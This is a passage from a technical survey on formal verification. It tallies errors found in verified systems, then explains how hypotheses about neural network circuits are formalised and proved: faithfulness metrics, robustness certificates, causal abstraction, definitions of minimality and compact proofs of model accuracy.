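| Hand-written proof of C on POWER processors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Intel Core i7 execution cluster | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 2 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Amazon's C library | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Notional Finance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-written Ada/SPARK software | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
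| lean-zip | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of the rows above** | **19** | **31** | **0** | **4** |
| seL4, before the proof was finished | about 150 | – | about 310 | – |
| Arm's v8-M specification | 12 | – | – | – |
| 50 theorems from the *Annals* | 11 | – | – | – |
| Collatz "disproof" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Several entries are judgement calls. The Ada/SPARK row counts the agents' evasions as one assumption error, although they happened in many places. The seL4 row leaves out the timer bug in release 14, which may have been a specification error.

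Of the 54 errors in the sum, 19 (35%) were in specifications. Including the assumption column raises this to 50 (93%). The larger figure means little because a sound proof rules out errors in the third column, so almost anything that goes wrong in a verified system has to involve the specification, the assumptions or unproved code. The 35% is more informative, but it depends on which systems are counted. It would be 45% without the three distributed systems and 30% without Amazon's library.

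Both percentages describe how known errors divide up, not how likely a verified system is to have one. A system may have no known errors because it is excellent or because nobody has looked for them, so estimating that likelihood would require searching a representative sample of verified systems equally hard. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) came closest to providing a list to sample from, with 65 candidates found through a questionnaire, suggestions and the research literature. It compares what each surveyed project proved, with which tools and at what cost, but not which errors came to light afterwards.

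The searches behind the table varied widely in effort. Csmith tested CompCert for six CPU-years, while the attack on lean-zip took about 19 hours. Method matters as much as effort, because testing a program with random inputs finds crashes, while examining specifications finds specification errors. Goldweber and colleagues examined specifications and found ten bugs in six systems.

Errors that people fixed before finishing a proof also make it hard to determine how often the specification was at fault. The seL4 researchers recorded theirs, and about 150 of 460 (33%) were in the abstract specification. IBM's figure of 20% vacuous passes also comes from first runs. Most projects publish no such record, and some have no clear point at which the proof was finished. Amazon's proofs, for example, run again with every change to the code.

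The table probably understates specification errors, because a weak specification attracts far less attention than a crashing server.

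## How is a hypothesis about a model's internals turned into a formal property?

Researchers usually describe what they find inside a neural network in ordinary language, such as "this circuit closes quotation marks by copying the type of the opening mark". Before anyone can prove such a claim, someone must define exactly what it means, and a wrong definition is a specification error, as it is for a kernel or a compiler.

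The sentence describes a real circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each unit had few connections. A Python string must close with the same type of quote that opened it, single or double. One of the models predicts the correct closing quote using a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early layer, a "quote detector" unit is positive for either type of opening quote, and a "quote type classifier" unit is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies the classifier's value from there to the end of the text, where it determines which quote the model predicts.

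### The choices behind a formula

The first choice is the domain D, here a set of texts. Gao and colleagues are confident of their description for the kind of text they tested, but only some units keep the same meaning on the model's wider training data. The choice of domain also matters for their circuit for closing nested lists, which measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. A longer list dilutes the signal, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. A theorem about short lists would have been true but would not have covered this failure. D can be a list of prompts, every text up to some length or, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a continuous region of inputs.

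Someone also has to decide which outputs count. A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (word or word-piece) that could come next, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 of them. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, compares only a small set T of candidates, here the two quotation marks. For a model or circuit F and a text x,

d_T(F, x) = the token t in T with the highest logit F_t(x)

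A model that would actually write "banana" still counts as right if it ranks the correct mark above the other one.

Next, the circuit needs something to be compared with. Let C be the circuit, M the whole model, and P a short program that returns the type of the opening mark. Two natural properties are

for all x in D, d_T(C, x) = P(x)

for all x in D, d_T(C, x) = d_T(M, x)

These differ wherever M makes a mistake. If M closes a string incorrectly, a circuit that agrees with P on that string does the task correctly but misdescribes M.

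A comparison can be uninformative if its reference is derived from the model being tested. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four numerical thresholds in advance for judging an explanation of a small transformer, then built the reference description from that transformer's weights. McCann points out that three of the four tests could not fail within that one model. The fourth compared the model's predictions with the correct answers, and the model missed the threshold by a factor of 1.74.

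### What happens to the rest of the network

A network cannot run with parts missing, so the researcher has to replace the activations outside the circuit with zeroes, average activations, or activations from another prompt (resampling). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that this choice can change which circuit is correct. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew its algorithm. At each position it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its edges matters only because it carries the position of each character, which is the same for every text. The circuit therefore needs this edge when the replacements are zeroes, which destroy the position information, but not when they come from resampling, which preserves it.

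The effect can be large in trained models. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The researchers who found it reported that it recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues varied the method in reasonable-looking ways and got scores above 100% and below 0%. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by resampling, then retested some of them with averages. On a task about documenting Python functions, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while the one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

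Researchers must also decide exactly what to delete. A circuit consists of selected edges, but many researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because the test includes edges outside the claimed circuit.

### "For all" or "on average"

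Most circuit research reports an average. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common formula:

faithfulness = E[m(C, x) − m(∅, x)] / E[m(M, x) − m(∅, x)]

E is the average over prompts, m is a measure of performance, such as the right token's logit minus the wrong one's (the gap), and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1, but a bad one can too. Suppose that m(∅, x) is 0 and the model's gap is 2 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's gap is 5 on the first and −1 on the second. Both averages are 2, so the circuit scores 1 despite choosing the wrong token on the second prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

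A "for all" property rules this out, but a single strange prompt is enough to make it false. Researchers can loosen the property, for example by requiring agreement on only 99% of inputs. They can also prove claims about averages. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers.

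The last choice is what the proof is about. Ordinary transformers are hard for automatic solvers to handle because attention multiplies activations by one another and normalisation (a step that rescales the activations) divides by a square root. Somani describes three options: translate a small circuit directly into logic, train a simpler network to imitate the circuit and prove things about the imitation, or alter the model until it is easy to verify. If the proof is about an imitation or an altered model, applying it to the original requires a bridge premise. Even the direct method proves things about exact fractions, while the real network uses rounded numbers.

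### Somani's four properties

| Property | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit always makes the same choice as the program. | for all x in D: d_T(C, x) = P(x) |
| Invariance | Differences that should not matter do not change the choice. | for all x, x′ in D: if R(x, x′), then d_T(C, x) = d_T(C, x′) |
| Edge necessity | Deleting any one edge changes the choice for at least one input. | for every edge e in C, there is an x in D: d_T(C, x) ≠ d_T(C without e, x) |
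| Robustness | Small disturbances of the final activations never change the choice. | for all x in D, and all η with no entry larger than ε in size: G_T(r(x) + η) = G_T(r(x)) |

The researcher chooses the relation R. For quotation marks, R(x, x′) could mean that two texts open with the same mark but differ in other ways. In the robustness formula, r(x) is the list of activations just before the network computes its logits, G_T is the choice that follows from such a list, and η is a disturbance added to the list. Deleting an edge means setting its contribution to zero.

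Some of these properties are weaker than their names suggest. A circuit that always answers "double quote" satisfies invariance. In the quotation-mark example, invariance adds nothing to equivalence, because if P depends only on the opening mark, a circuit that always agrees with P must give the same answer for any two texts with the same opening mark. Edge necessity requires only that each edge matter for at least one input, so an edge that matters for one prompt in a thousand could still satisfy it. M does not appear in any of the four formulas, so a circuit could have all four properties even if the model it came from computed its answers in some other way.

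Robustness is the one property that nobody could check by trying every case, since there are infinitely many disturbances. However, it reduces to simple arithmetic if the logits depend linearly on the final activations:

ℓ_t(r) = u_t · r + b_t

where u_t is the output vector of token t. Suppose the circuit chooses y, and let m be its margin over another candidate t, so that m = ℓ_y(r) − ℓ_t(r). Adding η to r changes the margin by (u_y − u_t) · η. The most harmful disturbance sets every entry of η to either ε or −ε, whichever lowers the margin, and so reduces it by

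ε × (sum of the absolute differences between the entries of u_y and u_t) = ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁

This sum is the L1 distance between the two output vectors. The choice is safe exactly when m is greater than ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁ for every other candidate. The certified radius of x, below which no disturbance can change the choice, is therefore

ρ(x) = the smallest value of m / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁ over all t in T other than y

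Two quotation marks give only one ratio to compute. If the margin is 0.6 and the L1 distance is 40, the radius is 0.6 / 40 = 0.015. A disturbance of 0.01 per entry can lower the margin by at most 0.4, leaving at least 0.2, while a disturbance of 0.015 can lower it to zero.

These disturbances are changes to the model's activations. Changing one word of a prompt may move the final activations by much more than 0.01, so the theorem does not establish that the circuit tolerates typing errors.

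### From 8,000 parameters to the scale of GPT-2

Somani first verified a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model had two tasks, closing quotation marks and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, each with 128 possible inputs. The quotation circuit had three edges and the bracket circuit had six, and both satisfied all four properties for ε = 0.01. As Somani notes, trying all 128 inputs is enough to establish equivalence, so this experiment mainly tested the extraction and the translation into logic.

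At first, the robustness proof did not carry over to a new training run. When Somani trained the same design again, the verifier returned "unknown" for both tasks. It had found no disturbance that changed a choice, but its method could not handle disturbances that crossed a boundary in the model's normalisation step. Half of the inputs lay close to such a boundary. A model retrained without normalisation passed.

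For the larger experiment, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 with an easier form of attention and removed all 25 of its normalisation steps. These changes made the model slightly worse at predicting web text, with a loss of 3.206 compared with 3.134 for a standard GPT-2 trained on the same data. Somani then searched for circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on a fresh set that could be used only once. An earlier pilot had shown the need for care, because its 128 prompts turned out to be just 16, each repeated eight times.

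In three rounds, the bracket circuit got 247 of 256 fresh prompts right, then 255 of 256, then 512 of 512. But the last version needed 340 edges and all 144 of the model's attention heads, so the search had hardly narrowed down which parts of the model matter. The quotation circuit passed two rounds and then, with 17 edges, missed one prompt in 512. The two tasks need essentially the same algorithm, so Somani attributes the difference to how this model happens to spread the two behaviours over its parts.

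After this, Somani stopped looking for a circuit that would also work on new prompts. The new domain was the final round's prompts, including those that had served as the fresh test. Half of the 1,280 prompts need a double quote and half need a single one. Somani published digital fingerprints of the list so that any change to it can be detected.

### How training avoided the installed program

The remaining obstacle was attention. Somani replaced the circuit's two attention heads with short programs that choose which position to read based only on the tokens and their order. A model usually needs more training after such a replacement. This caused problems even in the 8,000-parameter model, where ordinary training restored the right answers without making the model depend on the programs. Somani then changed the training to make the replaced heads matter, but the mechanism moved to a later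 head. Only a third method, which also replaced that head, produced circuits that depended on the programs and had all four properties.

At GPT-2 scale, even the third method was not enough. After many attempts, the model answered every prompt correctly, but it still did so with both programs removed. Somani then deleted the two heads from the model as it was before the replacement, and it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The model therefore already had a backup route, and the extra training had only extended it to the other 24 prompts.

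Somani's solution was to freeze every weight outside the two program heads. The remaining weights have no effect when those heads are deleted, so training them cannot create a new bypass. This brought the full model to 1,280 correct answers out of 1,280. One of the two heads proved unnecessary, which left a circuit with three edges:

embedding → first MLP layer → program head → logits

The verifier confirmed equivalence and invariance on all 1,280 prompts, and robustness for ε = 0.01. The smallest certified radius was 0.01515, close to the numerical example above. The whole check took 67 seconds because the verifier only had to compute the circuit's answers in exact fractions. Each of the three edges was necessary for 640 prompts, as expected of a chain. Cutting any edge separates the output from the input, so the circuit gives the same answer to every prompt and is wrong on half of them.

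Somani describes the verified object as "a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model", and does not claim that the original model's attention worked like the program or that the original had a three-edge circuit. The claim is also limited to the domain of 1,280 prompts. Somani kept a short artificial input from outside that domain on which the solver had found a counterexample. The full model also still has the backup route. With both program heads deleted, it again gets 1,256 prompts right, so on 98% of the domain it does not need the head that the proof is about.

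Somani also tried the method that leaves the model unchanged and proves properties of an imitation, using circuits from Gao and colleagues' work. A program proposed as an explanation of the quotation circuit matched the circuit on every example in the dataset. The solver then refuted that explanation by finding an input on which the two differ. Given "!", double quote, "!", the program chose a double quote, as the copying hypothesis predicts, but the circuit chose a single quote.

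### What "by copying" adds

Equivalence covers only part of the original sentence. A circuit that had memorised the answers to all 1,280 prompts would satisfy it without copying anything. A property that formalises "by copying" has to include the steps in between.

Causal abstraction is a general way to do this. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. In the quotation mark example, the algorithm is the high-level model H, which could have three variables: the opening mark X, the remembered type Y and the closing mark Z, with the rules Y = X and Z = Y. The network is the low-level model L, and its variables are its activations.

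An alignment links the two. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of activations, with a map from the values of the group to the values of the variable. It ignores any activations left over. In Gao and colleagues' circuit, Y could correspond to the quote type classifier, with positive values meaning "double" and negative values "single". Together these maps give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

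τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

L_i is the network with the intervention applied, and Solve gives the resulting values of all the variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it applied.

The usual intervention is a form of patching called an interchange intervention. It runs the network on a text with a single opening quote, but sets the classifier to the value it has on a text with a double one. According to H, the network should then close with a double quote. If it closes with a single quote, information about the opening mark is reaching the output by another route, and the abstraction fails. A network that had memorised a table of answers would probably fail too, unless it happened to store the type of the opening mark at the patched location.

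Geiger and colleagues work through a small network that decides whether two pairs of shapes are either both matching or both mismatched. Each of the four positions holds one of three shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs. They set the network's weights by hand to follow a simple algorithm, and a program confirmed that the equation holds for every interchange, including all 81³ = 531,441 combinations of one main input with two others that supply the swapped values.

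No one can run every interchange on a large trained network, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of sampled interchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. More generally, Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction by choosing how to measure the distance between two states, which interventions to sample and how often, and which statistic to report, such as the average distance. Other researchers use the largest distance, so the choice between "for all" and "on average" arises again. The alignment also needs limits, since a sufficiently complicated map could itself reproduce the algorithm's behavior.

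### Checking each step

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) split the network into a sequence of components and the explanation into the same number of steps, so that they could check the intermediate steps directly. For each step i, an abstraction function α_i turns activations into symbols, such as "double", and a concretisation function γ_i turns symbols back into activations.

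Write t_i(x) for the network's activations after i components, and h_i(x) for the explanation's symbols after i steps. Palumbo and colleagues' prefix equivalence axiom is that, for every i,

Pr[α_i(t_i(x)) = h_i(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

where Pr is the probability over inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, and ε is now the permitted error rate. The prefix replaceability axiom concerns the final output. Run the explanation for i steps, convert its symbols to activations with γ_i, and let the rest of the network finish. The output must match the network's normal output, again with probability at least 1 − ε. Each axiom has a counterpart that tests a single component:

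| | One component at a time | Everything up to step i |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the symbols inside | component equivalence | prefix equivalence |
| Compare the network's final output | component replaceability | prefix replaceability |

The right-hand column is necessary because small errors can add up. Each step of an explanation may be nearly right when it starts from the network's true state, but the explanation as a whole may still drift away from the network.

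These properties are statistical. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from a test set and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so the reported value is slightly above zero even for a perfect match. Their main example is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses can be made true. Each clause joins two items with "or", as in "A or not B". According to their explanation, the first layer turns the formula into a list of clauses, and the second tries different assignments of true and false.

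For the first layer, ε was 0.0000374, a perfect match on the test set, if "A or B" and "B or A" are treated as the same clause. If the order must also match, ε rises to 0.849, meaning the explanation is wrong about most inputs. Palumbo and colleagues argue that order should not count, since it makes no difference to the logic and little to the second layer. This seems right, but the published ε depends on this judgement about what the explanation is for.

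Palumbo and colleagues compared two explanations of the second layer's units, one simple and one more complicated. The complicated explanation predicted the units' states better, with an ε of 0.182 against 0.309. But when they substituted each explanation for the real components, the simple one changed the final answer less often (0.0029 against 0.0128). A researcher who tested only outputs would choose the simple explanation, although it misdescribes the internal state for up to 31% of inputs.

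Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The network's intermediate values are continuous, so requiring exact equality is too strict, and someone has to decide how close two values must be to count as equal. With rounding to one decimal place, the explanation of the second component failed completely, with an ε of 1. When they instead counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything downstream, ε fell to 0.000335, a perfect match. They acknowledge that this limits how well the check can validate the network's internal behaviour, since it ignores any internal difference that leaves the later results unchanged.

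## What do proofs about circuits show, and what depends on the definition chosen?

Palumbo and colleagues estimated their error rates from test inputs, so an explanation could pass and still fail on an untested input. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan instead prove, for small image networks, that a circuit agrees with its network on all of the infinitely many images in a continuous region.

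### Circuits that stay faithful nearby

The region B(x, ε) contains every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in a given image x. Let G(z) be the network's output for an image z, and let C(z | a) be the circuit's output when the activations outside the circuit have the values a. A circuit is input-robust if

for all z in B(x, ε): |C(z | a) − G(z)| ≤ δ

The values a stay fixed (at zero in the experiments), and δ is the largest disagreement the researchers accept.

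A circuit that works when the researcher fills the gaps with zeroes may fail with other values. Patching-robustness deals with this by keeping the image fixed and varying the replacements:

for all z in B(x, ε): |C(x | a(z)) − G(x)| ≤ δ

Here a(z) lists the activations that the full network has outside the circuit when it processes z.

Verifiers for neural networks normally check a single network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input-robustness, the two halves receive the same image. For patching-robustness, extra connections copy activations from the full network into the gaps in the circuit. The verifier then bounds how far apart the two outputs can be anywhere in the region. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and tries again, for up to 45 seconds in most experiments.

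To find a circuit, a program starts with the whole network and tries to delete one part at a time. A part is a single neuron in the digit network and, in the other networks, a filter that detects one small pattern across the image. The certified version keeps a deletion only if the verifier proves that the property still holds. The sampling version checks only the original images, three at a time. The table gives average results for input-robustness.

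| Network's task | Parts | ε | Sampling: parts kept | Sampling: share robust | Certified: parts kept | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

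The certified circuits are all robust because the program makes only deletions that the verifier has approved. They have only one to three more parts than the sampled ones, but each took minutes to find, while sampling took less than a third of a second. Three images are a weak test, though, and a search that also tried slightly altered images would probably have done better than the results in the sampling column.

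The size of a certified circuit depends heavily on the definition. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε to 0.05 for the digit network, the average circuit grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. In TaxiNet, an ε of 0.01 was enough for the circuit to include almost all eight filters. Circuits this large are faithful but explain very little, because they contain nearly the whole network.

The choice of output matters as much. The digit circuits in the table have to keep the correct digit's score within 2 of the network's score. The other nine scores are not limited, so a certified circuit could still give a different digit the highest score. Hadad and colleagues also tried two other criteria. Preserving at least half of the correct digit's lead over the runner-up required 12.0 neurons on average, and keeping all ten scores within 4 required 28.1. A "certified circuit for this digit" could therefore have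 about 12, 16 or 28 neurons, depending on the criterion.

Circuits found with zeroes or averages passed the verifier's check for patching-robustness in 33% to 63% of cases. These figures exclude checks that timed out, as 31% did on CIFAR-10. The certified search took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit.

The formula for patching-robustness makes it a weak test when the region is small. If ε is 0, the region contains only the image x, so the replacement activations are the network's own activations on x, and every circuit passes, even one with no parts. For larger ε, the empty circuit passes whenever the network's own output varies by no more than δ across the region. A small region can therefore make a part look dispensable because its activation hardly changes there. The certified digit circuits had 23.2 neurons at ε = 0.05 but 11.3 at ε = 0.005.

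In an experiment that required both kinds of robustness at once, one search deleted every neuron and returned an empty circuit. Hadad and colleagues recognised that the property held vacuously and excluded the case. An empty circuit is easy to spot, but a reader could not tell from the certificate if a circuit had lost half its important parts for the same reason.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

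Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that does the job, and many describe their circuits as minimal. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the word with a toy network built from XOR, written ⊕. The XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so any bit XORed with itself gives 0. The network has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
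- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six:

x₂ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₁) ⊕ ((x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂)) ⊕ 0 = x₂

The two brackets cancel, so the network returns x₂. A circuit is any subset of the nodes, and it is faithful if it also returns x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimality | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Hadad and colleagues' example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
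| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one node whose deletion breaks it. | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Deleting any single node breaks it. | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Deleting any group of nodes breaks it. | v₂, v₄ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes. | v₁ | 1 |

The minimal circuit has five, three, two or one nodes, depending on the definition of minimality. In the five-node circuit, v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, leaving only v₁'s contribution. Deleting v₁ changes the output to 0, so the circuit is quasi-minimal.

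The three-node circuit computes x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂. Without v₁ it returns 0, and without only v₂ or only v₃ it returns x₁ ⊕ x₂, so no single node can be removed without changing the function it computes. But v₂ and v₃ can be removed together, because they cancel each other.

The two-node circuit computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Removing either node, or both, makes the output wrong, yet v₁, a node outside this circuit, computes x₂ alone.

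The five-node example does not distinguish the first two definitions. Deleting any one of its nodes changes the output, so it is locally minimal as well as quasi-minimal. The full six-node network is quasi-minimal because deleting v₁ breaks it, but it is not locally minimal because deleting v₆, which is always 0, does not break it. Of the network's 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful, and all 16 are quasi-minimal. In this case, a proof of quasi-minimality rules out no faithful circuit, not even the complete network.

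Different definitions can also select different mechanisms. Node v₁ copies x₂, while v₂ and v₄ bring in x₁ and then cancel it. Someone who reads a correct proof that v₂ and v₄ form a subset-minimal circuit might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the network needs x₁ to produce its answer.

Weak definitions are tempting because they take little computation to check. For a network with 72 parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about seven calls to the verifier, while finding a locally minimal one may take 2,628. For cardinal minimality, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of parts whose removal breaks the full network. A faithful circuit must include at least one part from every blocking set, so it can't be smaller than the smallest selection that does this. If the verifier certifies that selection as faithful, it is a smallest possible circuit. This worked in some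 runs on the digit network, but it took thousands of verifier calls per image.

The argument about blocking sets assumes that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This fails in the XOR network, where v₁ is faithful but v₁ with v₂ is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the assumption holds for circuits with both kinds of robustness if two conditions are met. The patching region must include the input region, and any mixture of activations from different images in the patching region must also arise from a single image there. The second condition is strong for a network with several layers, because later activations depend on earlier ones and a mixture will often match no single image. Where this condition fails, the circuit is still certified as robust, but the proof that it is minimal no longer applies.

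### Turning an explanation into a shorter proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used an explanation of a model's mechanism to shorten the proof of its accuracy. Each of their one-layer transformers has a single attention head and is meant to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

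Their "cubic" proof uses part of this explanation. Because attention takes a weighted average, it is enough to check inputs that contain the largest number, the final number and at most one other value. If the model is right on every such input formed from a list, it is also right on the list itself. The number of cases then scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴. Even shorter proofs replace the table of attention scores with an approximation based only on the size of each number.

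Proofs must also allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. An experimenter can set those parts of the network to zero or to their average, but a proof has to assume the values that would do the most harm. The results, averaged over 151 trained models, show the price:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
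| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one, and its figure is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the figure by another 25 points. The last two rows also show that a low figure can come from a clumsy proof as well as from a poor explanation.

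Each of these theorems gives a lower bound, b, on the model's accuracy. Attention and copying appear in some of the proofs but not in the theorems, and the exhaustive proof gives the best b without using them. The bound also doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong. A guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on almost 790,000 of the possible inputs, and those inputs could all have something in common.

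The proof provides only evidence about the mechanism. A wrong explanation produces a weak theorem rather than a false one, because the proof checks the explanation against the model's weights. If a short proof gives a high value of b, the explanation must have captured much of what makes the model accurate.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used this to compare rival explanations. Their networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. For the proof, the researchers build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, they calculate this network's margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score. They also calculate an upper limit on how much smaller the trained network's margin could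 be. Wherever the idealised network's margin is greater than this limit, the trained network must be right.

An earlier explanation, based on families of rearrangements that each neuron treats alike, gave a proved accuracy of 0% for all 100 networks. Wu and colleagues' explanation gave a proved accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half the networks it also proved nothing, and inspection showed that many of these did not fit the explanation.

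Ordinary interventions had not revealed the problem with the earlier explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not be true, the results still supported it. The researchers consider a high bound strong evidence for an explanation but a bound of 0% only weak evidence against one, because people translate explanations into proofs informally and may make the proof more pessimistic than necessary.

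Some later theorems do describe the inside of a network. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 59. They explain the MLP layer as an approximate calculation of an area under a curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs from −π to π, c is a candidate answer, k is one of a few frequencies the network uses, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle to an approximation of the integral.

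The curve cannot be too steep, so the widths of the rectangles limit the error for all inputs at once. Yip and colleagues proved that, in the main model, the relative error in the nonlinear part of this calculation is at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. They also tried every input and found that the actual error was 0.03 to 0.05. Their theorem comes closer to a claim about mechanism than a theorem about accuracy would, but it doesn't prove that the network gives the right answer.

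*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a stronger result about modular addition: certain networks almost surely reach perfect accuracy as their hidden layer grows without limit. These networks are idealised and built from square and cosine waves, so the theorem applies to a trained network only with a bridge premise linking it to the idealised ones.

### How far the proofs have scaled

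As of June 2026, compact proofs did not give useful results for whole language models. Researchers had been writing a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a replacement network that represents many layers of a model with a single set of features. The difficulty is that errors accumulate. If eₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, then

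eₗ ≤ Kₗ · eₗ₋₁ + (new error in layer l)

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify a difference. If ten layers could each triple an error, an initial error of 0.01 might grow to 0.01 × 3¹⁰, or about 590, even with no new errors. Real errors often partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone shows why they do. Gross and colleagues had already met the problem within a single attention head.

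The main experiments in *Interactions between crosscoder features* used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The method gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but vacuous bounds for the whole model. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this problem makes proof too strict a standard for large networks.

Other researchers have worked with larger models by measuring some of the errors instead of proving limits on them. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces each block of the language model TinyLlama with a more structured substitute. A theorem checked in Lean shows how errors in the blocks combine into an error for the whole model, but the figures it uses are measured. If a block's error is larger on an input that wasn't measured, the conclusion about the whole model may be false even though the theorem is true.

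Full proofs exist for parts of models at the scale of GPT-2. Somani's proof covers a three-edge circuit on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead prove that an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, change slightly. They examined two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had labelled as detectors of repeated words. With changes of up to 0.0005 per number, they certified one head on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one prompt. With changes of up to 0.002, they could certify neither head.

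For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate the error of their approximation by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor. They call these results sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests, but sampling can miss the largest error, so this is not a proof. They also have a fully proved limit on the error, but in a small four-layer model it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. Even with sampling, they certified only 41.1% of the cases they tried on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, at about 45 minutes per sample. A direct search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases.

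The regions in these certificates are also very small. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. A region that size contains infinitely many lists of numbers, but the original prompt is the only text in it.

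## Do the features named in a property match what the model computes?

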